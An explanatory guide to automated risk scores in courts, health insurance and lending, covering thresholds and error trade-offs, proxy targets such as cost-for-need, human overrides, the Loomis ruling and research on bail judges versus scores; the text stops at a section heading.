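# What to do when an AI decision in law, medicine or finance conflicts with moral principles

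## How courts, hospitals and lenders use automated decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, even if a person formally approves it. Judges in many American courts see a risk score before deciding whether to release or jail a defendant. Insurers use software to review doctors' requests for treatment, and lenders have scored loan applicants for decades. Most of these decisions trouble nobody, but some seem morally wrong to the judge, nurse or loan officer involved, or to the person affected. What to do then depends a good deal on how the decision was made.

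### From a file to a consequence

An automated decision has four stages: data about a person, a prediction computed from the data, a threshold (the score above or below which the system, or its user, acts) and an action. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring sheet used between arrest and trial, has all four and is simple enough to calculate by hand. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 past cases.

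Suppose police arrest a man for burglary. He has another charge pending, an old conviction for shoplifting, and he missed one court hearing last year. The points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives him 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. (Two missed hearings in the past two years would have added 4 points, and one from longer ago only 1.) His total of 4 converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the sheet has no place to record why he missed the hearing.

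A score of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing what people with that score go on to do. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) compared scores with court attendance in 10,871 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts. Court appearance rates were 90.0 percent for defendants with a score of 1, 63.3 percent for those with a 4, and 48.5 percent for those with a 6. About 37 in 100 defendants with a score of 4 therefore missed a hearing, but the score does not show which ones. The score's area under the curve, a common measure of predictive accuracy, was 0.713, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that if one defendant who missed court and one who appeared are picked at random, the one who missed will have the higher score about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

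Then comes the threshold. A county might decide to detain or closely supervise everyone with a 5 or a 6. It will make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a person the court acts against who posed no risk, here someone who would have turned up anyway. A false negative is a person the court leaves alone who then fails to appear. Applied to the New Mexico figures, four possible thresholds give roughly these counts:

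| Court acts on scores of | People it acts against | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 710 | 344 | 2,293 |
| 5 and above | 1,714 | 846 | 1,791 |
| 4 and above | 2,914 | 1,606 | 1,351 |
| 3 and above | 4,927 | 3,071 | 803 |

This is an illustration, since New Mexico has no such single cut-off. About four in ten of these defendants were also under some form of supervision, which may have led a few to attend court who would otherwise have stayed away. Still, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 catches another 440 people who would miss court, but it also means acting against another 760 who would not. Statistics can't settle whether that is worth it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, call the choice of threshold a normative matter. A person has to decide how bad each error is relative to the other,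 and a short formula then gives the threshold.

The trade-off is harsher when the predicted outcome is rare. The PSA also produces a separate flag for violence, and 87.3 percent of the 1,388 New Mexico defendants who were flagged had no new arrest or charge for violence before trial.

Local policy determines the last stage, which is the action. Each jurisdiction has to write its own table matching scores to release conditions, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix. As Severson and colleagues point out, the same score can lead to different conditions in different places. These conditions matter morally as much as the score's accuracy, because a defendant who gets a false positive may lose his job if he is jailed for three weeks but is only inconvenienced by a few extra text reminders.

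The same two kinds of error occur in the other fields. For a lender, a false positive is refusing an applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is lending to someone who defaults. For an insurer reviewing claims, a false positive is refusing care the patient needed, and a false negative is paying for care that did no good.

Faults can enter at any stage, and they look much the same from the outside. The Dutch probation service used a reoffending score called OxRec to advise prosecutors and judges. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), found that formulas in the software had been swapped and that about a quarter of the recommendations misjudged the risk. This was an error in the prediction stage. The score also used the person's neighbourhood and income, which might amount to indirect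 discrimination, according to answers to parliament in the Dutch official record (Officiële bekendmakingen). Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this second problem, because it lies in the choice of data.

A subtler fault is a bad proxy target, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of what its users care about. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from an American health policy organisation, cites the standard example. Some health algorithms predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Because Black patients often have less access to care, less is spent on them, and the algorithms greatly underestimated how much care they needed. A model can make this error even when it predicts costs quite accurately.

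### Three degrees of automation

The software's share of a decision varies, and the official description is a poor guide to it. In the mildest arrangement, the software makes a recommendation that a person weighs with everything else and can reject. American courts officially work this way. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's courts, notes that states have made sentencing risk scores advisory, neither mandatory nor presumptive.

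In a stronger arrangement, the output is a default that stands unless someone objects. Poland's employment offices used one between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that got different amounts of help, and advisers could change the result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that advisers could rarely do so in practice because they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear rules on when to step in, and because some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

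In the most extreme cases, nobody examines the decision. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many passed them through without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. This can happen even with simple software. KFF reports that the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk, without checking medical necessity case by case. The administrator agreed to a settlement that set up a fund for the patients.

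Robodebt and the Polish scheme both nominally had human reviewers. The EDPS borrows the word "quasi-automation" for such decisions, and proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's output, its owner should treat it as fully automated. This seems right as a precaution, but people don't always defer to the system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomised field trial of the PSA, judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. They find no sign of over-reliance in court. The degree of automation should therefore be measured separately in each office, starting with how often staff depart from the output and what happens to them when they do.

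### What is in use in 2026

Criminal courts typically use old, simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most instruments now in use rest on classical statistics, and they could identify only one real deployment of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. COMPAS, a commercial product long disputed over racial fairness, appears to approximate a linear formula. The PSA is used across Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah and in many counties and cities. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* gives 2026 as the date for three of those counties and cities. Scores also inform sentencing and parole.

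In medicine, automated systems make clinical recommendations, such as a rating for a mammogram or a drug for a depressed patient. Insurers also use them in coverage review, when deciding whether to pay for treatment, often before it is given (prior authorization). American insurance regulators surveyed 93 companies and found that 84 percent were using AI or machine learning. Among those selling individual major medical cover, 68 percent were using or exploring it for prior authorization and 71 percent for managing the use of care more broadly, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The last two figures include insurers that were only exploring the technology, so the share that relies on it for actual decisions must be smaller.

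The US government is also testing AI review through WISeR, a six-state pilot in traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Contractors' software makes an initial decision, and a licensed clinician must sign off before a denial (PYMNTS, *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*). Officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. Doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous" (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Before it began, 61 percent of doctors in a 2025 American Medical Association survey worried that AI would lead to more denials of care they consider necessary (cited in Undark, 2026).

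Lenders use credit scores to rank applicants by how likely they are to fall behind on payments, and they choose the cut-off for approval and the interest rate for each band of scores. Banks also use software to monitor customers' payments for fraud and money laundering. Within the same bank, some alerts may send the case to an analyst, while others may block the account without waiting for a person to review it.

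Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, are used mostly for the reading and writing around these decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges. Of the 112 who answered, more than 60 percent had used an AI tool in their judicial work and 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily, chiefly for legal research. These shares are rough because only 22 percent of the judges responded. In health insurance, KFF reports that clinicians use language models to summarise visits and draft authorization requests, and that patients use them to write appeals against denials. Banks use them to answer customers and summarise the file on a suspicious payment. Used this way, a language model produces no score or threshold to inspect. If it overlooks a precedent or misstates a patient's history,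 the error enters the decision as ordinary prose.

### The principles each field already professes

Law, medicine and finance can judge their software by principles they already have. In law, due process means the state may not take a person's liberty without a fair procedure, which includes a chance to know the case and answer it. Individual consideration means a court judges a defendant on his own conduct and circumstances. Risk scores can make both harder to uphold. After a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a COMPAS score, he objected that he could not examine how the proprietary formula worked or how it used his sex. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but *Assessing Risk*, an article on sentencing in Virginia, predicts that the due process question will return. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025) finds the same tension between prediction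 and individualized justice in the ten years Pennsylvania spent developing its own risk assessment tool.

Judges generalise too. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a crude rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of three-quarters of the participating magistrates, whatever factors they believed they were weighing.

Medical ethics is usually stated as four principles, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Autonomy is the patient's right to make informed choices about their own body. Beneficence is the duty to act for the patient's good, and nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm. Justice is the fair distribution of care and its burdens. These principles can conflict even when no automated system is involved. Refusing an expensive scan of doubtful value may serve justice, because the money treats someone else, but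 fail the patient who turns out to have needed it.

The finance industry professes two principles, equal treatment and fair dealing. Equal treatment means that applicants who pose the same risk get the same terms whatever their race or sex. Fair dealing means not misleading customers or exploiting their weakness. Human review doesn't guarantee either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that if the software is designed to favour the lender's profits and the reviewer has the same aim, the reviewer may approve an excessive price for a loan.

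An automated decision can conflict with a moral principle because of its result or because of the procedure behind it. Jailing the man in the burglary case might be wrong because he would have come to court, or because nobody asked him why he missed the last hearing. The second objection can hold even if the score is right about him. The software applies its designers' values rather than a moral view of its own. Designers build in those values, knowingly or not, when they choose what to predict, which facts to count and how heavily to weigh them. For instance, the PSA's score for new arrests adds 2 points for being 22 or younger, the same as for a past sentence to incarceration. That is defensible if the only aim is to forecast arrests, but someone who thinks youth is a reason for leniency will see it as backwards. Similarly, insurers' software that learns from past claims decisions carries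 forward the standards the insurer applied before, whether generous or stingy.

### The order of steps

A person who thinks an automated decision is wrong can take the following steps in order. The early steps are quick and sometimes make the later ones unnecessary. If harm is imminent, a temporary hold on the decision comes first.

1. Find out what the conflict is about. The missed hearing may be a clerical error, in which case correcting the record ends the matter.
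2. Decide whether to override, that is, to act against the software's output in this one case. The person who overrides can be the one who is wrong, so this takes a reason that would survive a colleague's questions.
3. Make human review effective, with enough time, information and authority to change the result.
4. Hear the affected person, who may know the one fact that is missing from the file. In some places the law already gives that person a right to human review.
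5. Where everyone agrees on the facts and two defensible principles still call for different decisions, settle which should prevail.
6. Change the system or stop it if the fault will recur, and trace the people whom earlier decisions wronged.
7. Establish who answers for the result: the official who signed, the institution that set the threshold or the company that built the model.

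## Working out what the conflict is about

The burglary defendant with a score of 4 has about a 37 percent chance of missing court. His lawyer could object to jailing him on several grounds. The record of a missed hearing last year might be a clerk's mistake, or he might have missed it because he was in hospital. The lawyer might also argue that the score counts a forgotten date the same as running away, that 37 percent is too low a risk to jail anyone for, or that a court shouldn't jail people for things they haven't done yet. Any of these objections might be stated in court as "this is unfair", but they call for different remedies, and the lawyer may also be wrong.

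| Question | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Are the input facts wrong? | The file disagrees with other records, or an entry is blank | Correct the record and recalculate |
| Does the person deciding know something relevant that the model lacks? | A specific fact about this one person, which others can check | Override this decision and write down the fact |
| Does the model predict a proxy target? | The model is accurate by its own measure, yet a whole group fares badly | Change the target |
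| Does the threshold express a moral weighting the objector rejects? | The objector accepts the risk figure and would accept a different cut-off | Ask whoever sets the threshold to reconsider it |
| Do two defensible principles clash? | No new fact and no other cut-off would settle the matter | Decide openly which principle prevails |
| Is the objection itself biased or uninformed? | It fades when the person belongs to another group, or nobody can state the reason for it | Let the decision stand |

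It makes sense to start with the first two questions, because they concern one person and may take only minutes to answer. The third usually requires records on many people, which a judge or nurse rarely has available.

### Wrong facts in the file

Input errors are often less obvious than a mixed-up file, because many of the "facts" are somebody's interpretation of a vague category. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around American pretrial services. Virginia's risk score counts whether a defendant has a job, which the training defines as working at least 20 hours a week or being someone's main caregiver. One officer told Riley that he counts any work that fills those hours, with or without tax records, because he thinks the item is meant to measure structured time. An officer who required payslips would give a defendant without them a different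 score. The PSA has a similar problem with "violent" convictions, a category that doesn't match local criminal codes exactly.

Missing data can count against a person too. Virginia's officers have to interview defendants in jail to complete the score. Some suspected that jail staff, to avoid arranging interviews, falsely reported that defendants had declined, and a public defender said that courts hold a note of non-cooperation against the client. So it is worth checking whether each entry is true and whether an officer in the next county would have entered the same thing. If officers would enter different things, the office needs a written definition as well as a corrected file.

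Many of the people Riley interviewed admitted to changing the inputs or outputs, some for moral reasons. Virginia lets officers override a recommendation openly if they justify it in writing. This is better, because an officer who thinks the threshold is too harsh and changes a fact to get a more lenient result leaves a false record, and nobody else can see that the disagreement was about values.

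A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what staff do when the inputs are wrong and nobody has warned them. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or referred in another call. If the removal score was 18 or more, the case was labeled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. But some database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so some displayed scores were too low and others too high.

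De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used 27,575 records from before and after the launch to recalculate the scores and compare them with the workers' decisions. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. When the displayed score was 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher, workers sent almost 60 percent of cases for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of other cases displayed in that range. They seem to have chosen well, because after investigation the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

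Workers did less well with false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary investigations of families. They investigated 66 percent of all cases with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that should not have had it. Below the highest scores, there was no equally clear sign that workers discounted inflated scores.

The study recorded workers' decisions but not their thinking, so it can't show how often they noticed an error. Someone who heard an alarming call might have sent it for investigation without considering whether the score was wrong. But workers didn't ignore the tool completely. After the launch, they investigated 71 percent of the cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, up from 58 percent before it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which suggests that they were correcting individual cases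 without realising that the software was broken. It probably helped that workers could open the original records and had learned the job before the score existed, so a recruit who has only worked with the score may not do as well.

People find it much harder to spot a model that performs poorly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. An outside test on 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from that how a model performs across a population.

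### The broken leg

Sometimes the file is accurate but leaves out something that matters. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the person making the prediction has just heard that the professor broke a leg, so they would disregard the formula. Private information like this, a relevant fact that the human decision-maker has and the model lacks, is the best reason for overriding a single decision.

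The example is persuasive because anyone can check the fact and its effect on the evening is obvious. Few facts in a courtroom are as easy to check or have such obvious effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful information that only a judge has, such as expressions of remorse, from noise. By noise they mean cues, such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, that sway the decision but predict little or nothing. But a judge reads remorse largely from demeanour, so the same behaviour in court could be useful information or noise, and the judge may be unable to tell which.

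A decision-maker should also check whether the score already includes the fact. The burglary defendant's score of 4 already takes his other pending charge into account, so a judge who treats him as a higher risk because of that charge counts it twice.

The judge also has to estimate how far the fact should move the prediction. Suppose a defendant has a 60 percent risk of missing court, but his sister has promised to drive him there, and such promises are four times as common among defendants who appear as among those who don't. Out of 100 defendants with his score, 60 would miss court and 40 would appear. Dividing the 60 by four to account for the promise gives 15, so his risk becomes 15 / (15 + 40), or about 27 percent. If the promise were only 1.2 times as common among those who appear, his risk would still be about 56 percent. Nobody will know the exact ratio, but writing down a guess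 makes the judge consider whether the promise is strong evidence or merely reassuring.

### Proxy targets

The health algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical needs is the best-documented case of a bad proxy target. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores, inputs and target, which outsiders can rarely get for a commercial product. The hospital they studied used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and primary care appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

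The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 with each patient's health in the following year. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the white patients' 3.8. The model didn't use race as an input. It predicted the next year's medical spending, and was about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so at the same score they tended to be sicker.

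To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target. When the target was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group. Predicting only avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, raised this to 21.0 percent, and predicting chronic conditions raised it to 26.7 percent. The chronic-conditions model would be slightly less useful to an insurer mainly interested in finding expensive patients, because the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending, compared with 16.5 percent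 for the cost model.

Doctors, who had the final say on most enrolments, barely corrected the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. A random draw of patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent. Overriding is a poor remedy for a bad target because a doctor looking at one patient can't see that a whole group's scores are too low.

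Changing the target worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) recommends a proxy audit before a system goes into use, to establish what the target measures and for whom, and to compare scores with clinical records group by group. This needn't take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*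 re-examined the three targets from the original study and found that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes between targets that someone could measure but doesn't, such as detailed health needs, and targets that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes a person commits. Criminal justice is harder because its target is of the second kind. Courts use arrests as a substitute, and arrests depend partly on where the police are.

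Adding more data can then make a model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes two people with the same arrest record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record where there are more police. But he is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests will raise his score because of his address when it should lower it. The paper proves that leaving out an input with a linear effect improves prediction of the real outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, the proxy rises with that input while the real outcome falls, or the reverse. Applying this result to crime requires an assumption about policing that the data can't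 confirm, but it still gives even someone who cares only about accuracy a reason to distrust neighbourhood data like that in the Dutch OxRec score.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes that when a model's real target can't be measured directly, the model should be tested against several acceptable proxies and against something it should not predict, such as race or a different outcome. A score that closely tracks what it should not predict is suspect, even if it predicts one of the acceptable proxies well.

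A model can also mislead because it learned from the results of past decisions. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites work showing that the risk seen under past decisions can differ from the risk under the decision now being considered. For instance, if a hospital has always treated a dangerous condition immediately, those patients will have done well, and a model may rate the next patient with it as low risk. That rating is right only if the hospital keeps treating such patients immediately.

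### The threshold formula

Suppose the facts are right, nobody has private information and the model predicts the right thing. Two people can still disagree about whether to act, because they weigh the two possible errors differently. Let p be the probability of the harmful outcome, C_FP the moral cost of a false positive and C_FN the moral cost of a false negative. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Not acting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

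(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a defendant has a 60 percent risk. Someone who thinks wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally bad gives each a weight of 1. The threshold for detention is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the court should detain him. Someone who thinks wrongful detention is four times worse gets a threshold of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the court should release him. They agree about the prediction and differ only in their values, so a more accurate model wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on a week in jail.

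The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the moral weighting a threshold implies, even if the people who chose the threshold never discussed one. On the New Mexico figures, detaining everyone with a score of 4 makes sense only if a missed hearing is at least 1.7 times as bad as jailing someone who would have turned up (63 divided by 37). Even among people with a 6, the highest score, only 51.5 percent missed court. So someone who thinks needless jailing is 10 percent worse than a missed hearing has a threshold of 52.4 percent and should detain nobody based on this score alone.

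A false negative is much worse for violent crimes than for other crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold, and on this reasoning they should. But the PSA's violence flag was wrong about roughly seven in eight of the New Mexico defendants it flagged, so detaining everyone flagged is justified only if a missed violent offence is about seven times as bad as a needless detention. People will disagree sharply about that weighting, but it is more useful to argue about than whether the software is "biased".

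The simple formula leaves out the harm of detention to people who would have missed court, who also lose their jobs and see less of their children. Subtracting that harm from C_FN accounts for it. If C_FP and C_FN both start at 1 and the harm of a correct detention is 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, and the defendant with a 60 percent risk is released. For a mild action such as a text reminder, C_FP is so small that the threshold can be very low.

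Anyone who objects to the threshold should take it up with whoever set it, such as the county officials who wrote the table of release conditions. A judge who quietly applies their own threshold may have better values than the county, but defendants with the same risk will then be jailed or released depending on which judge they get.

### When principles clash

Asking the objector what threshold would be acceptable is a quick way to tell a dispute about weights from a deeper one. An objector who answers "80 percent" disagrees about weights, while one who says no percentage would do is appealing to a principle that the formula doesn't contain, for example that the state may jail people only for what they have done.

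The psychologist Gordon Allport made a related objection to prediction itself. He argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so. This is a serious moral position if it means that courts must look at the individual before taking away his liberty, and improving the model would not meet that demand. It fails as an argument against using statistics at all, because it would also rule out relying on a judge's experience, which comes from earlier defendants too.

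Obermeyer and colleagues note that hospitals choose patients for extra care on the assumption that the sickest will benefit most. If that assumption is false, the hospital has to choose between helping those who are worst off and doing the most good with the places it has. Both aims are defensible, and a perfect measure of illness wouldn't help the hospital choose between them. Some measures of fairness between groups also conflict mathematically, so a system can fail one of them because it satisfies another.

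The factual questions should come before the conclusion that two values conflict. People are tempted to reach that conclusion early because it flatters everyone involved. Before the 2019 study, a hospital could have described its enrolment problem as a conflict between efficiency and racial justice, when most of the problem came from a badly chosen target.

### Testing the objection

The objector's own intuition may be at fault. One test is to imagine the same case with a person from another group. A loan officer who wants to overturn a young white applicant's refusal should ask whether the same file would have drawn the same sympathy if the applicant were Black, or 60, or had a foreign name. Offices can run this test as an experiment. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, suggest giving health professionals two patient profiles that are identical except for a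 name associated with a different ethnic group, and comparing the treatment they recommend. The worry is realistic, since Riley cites evidence that judges' overrides more often favour white defendants. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Allegheny workers' willingness to follow the tool did not differ by race in a way that would have added to existing disparities.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an objection is sound. Kusner and Loftus warn that few aspects of group identity are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. An objection that fails the test may still be sound, because group membership is sometimes relevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that treating women like men can overestimate women's risk of reoffending, so a judge who would release a woman but not a man with the same record might have a good reason, but should be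 able to state it.

The other test is to state the reason as a rule and apply it to similar cases. "He has a job to lose" becomes "release defendants with this score who have a job". The judge can then look through the last twenty defendants with the same score. If eight had jobs and the judge detained six of them, either those six decisions were wrong or the job isn't the real reason for this one. Sometimes this produces a rule good enough to propose as a change to the system.

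An objection can also be sincere and even-handed but uninformed. A doctor who has just seen a model make a bad mistake may stop trusting it, even if the doctor makes the same mistake more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe experiments in which people still preferred human judgement after seeing evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Before showing objectors the error rates of the model and of staff working without it, it helps to ask them to guess both.

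A person who can't immediately state a reason may still be right. An experienced nurse can sense that a patient is deteriorating before being able to say why. If the patient can safely wait, it makes sense to hold the decision for an hour and examine the patient again, looking for a fact that someone else could check.

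## Overriding a risk score in court

A judge who has asked all these questions may still think the score supports the wrong decision. American judges can usually reject the score, and they often do. Research on the outcomes of these overrides is discouraging for judges who believe they can predict better than the score. It is much less informative about overrides made for other reasons, such as mercy. The law does not always allow overrides for those reasons.

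### What the law allows

The best-known ruling is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard Loomis's appeal over the secret formula behind his COMPAS score. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The presentence report rated him a high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also included a warning that the scores should not be used to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The trial judge nonetheless cited the score, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

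The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do with such a score. They may use it to find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, to set the conditions of probation, and to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor on community supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court reasoned that COMPAS estimates treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, while a sentence also has to serve purposes such as deterrence and retribution.

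Under the ruling, any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry these warnings:

- The maker of COMPAS treats the way it weighs the factors as a trade secret.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant checking as populations change.
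- Its developers built it for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, rather than for sentencing.

The distinction the court drew is hard to apply. For a defendant who faces either prison or probation, asking whether he can live safely in the community is nearly the same as asking whether he should go to prison. The trial judge satisfied the court by saying that he would have given the same sentence without the score, a claim that is almost impossible to check. Chief Justice Roggensack, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, tried to sharpen the rule by saying that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, doubted that this would change much, because a high score will still make a minimum sentence less likely, all else being equal.

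Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with about 10 percent of scores because of circumstances the tool can't account for, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court expected judges to use the same discretion. So a Wisconsin judge needs no special justification for departing from a score, but must give other reasons for the sentence when following one.

This limit binds only Wisconsin's courts. Indiana's Supreme Court had set a similar one in 2010, allowing scores to shape how an offender serves a sentence but not its overall length. Kentucky's legislature required sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk assessment. Bail has separate rules, which in some places require judges to consider only risk. A judge therefore has to check the local statute and any court rule on AI before relying on a general principle about discretion.

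### Testing bail judges against the score

It is hard to check whether a judge's overrides were right, because courts learn who misses a hearing or comes back on a new charge only among the defendants the judge released. When a judge jails someone against the recommendation, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. Judges also differ in strictness, so one who releases few people may see few missed hearings without being good at judging which defendants are risky.

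Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around both problems. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each case, judges saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The recommendation was to detain only if the new-arrest score was 6. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

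Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. The judges therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released just over 70 percent of them and others more than 95 percent. For each of the 62 judges, the economists plotted the release rate against the misconduct rate, meaning the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone.

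They then repeated the exercise using only defendants who scored below a cut-off, and moved the cut-off step by step. This showed what the misconduct rate would have been, at any release rate, if the court had released people strictly in order of their scores. Finally, they compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. This comparison tests only whether judges chose the right people to release, not how lenient or strict they were in general.

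About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score, and about 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The other 10 percent did better than the score. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 percent in the later version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. For every 1,000 defendants, the averages work out roughly like this:

| How the court chooses | Released | Missed court or had a new arrest | Misconduct rate |
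|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 830 | 132 | 15.9% |
| Lowest scores first | 830 | 112 | 13.5% |
| At random | 830 | 122 | 14.7% |
| Everyone released | 1,000 | 147 | 14.7% |

The judges jailed 170 people in every 1,000. Releasing them too would have added only about 15 people who missed court or had a new arrest, around 9 percent of those jailed. That would make the jailed people less likely to miss court or be arrested than the people the judges released. The margin of error is too wide to be sure of that, but there is little sign that the judges were picking out the dangerous people.

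The 69 percent figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90 percent figure is more reliable, and it was 91 percent when the economists weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a more cautious estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who used other data and weaker assumptions and found that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Since that is a minimum, the two results don't contradict each other.

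The way the city ran its hearings also made good judgement difficult. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders offered little. A judge who asks a defendant no questions is unlikely to learn that he was in hospital on the day of his last hearing. Judges who hold fuller hearings might do better, but this study can't show whether they do.

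### What the better judges attended to

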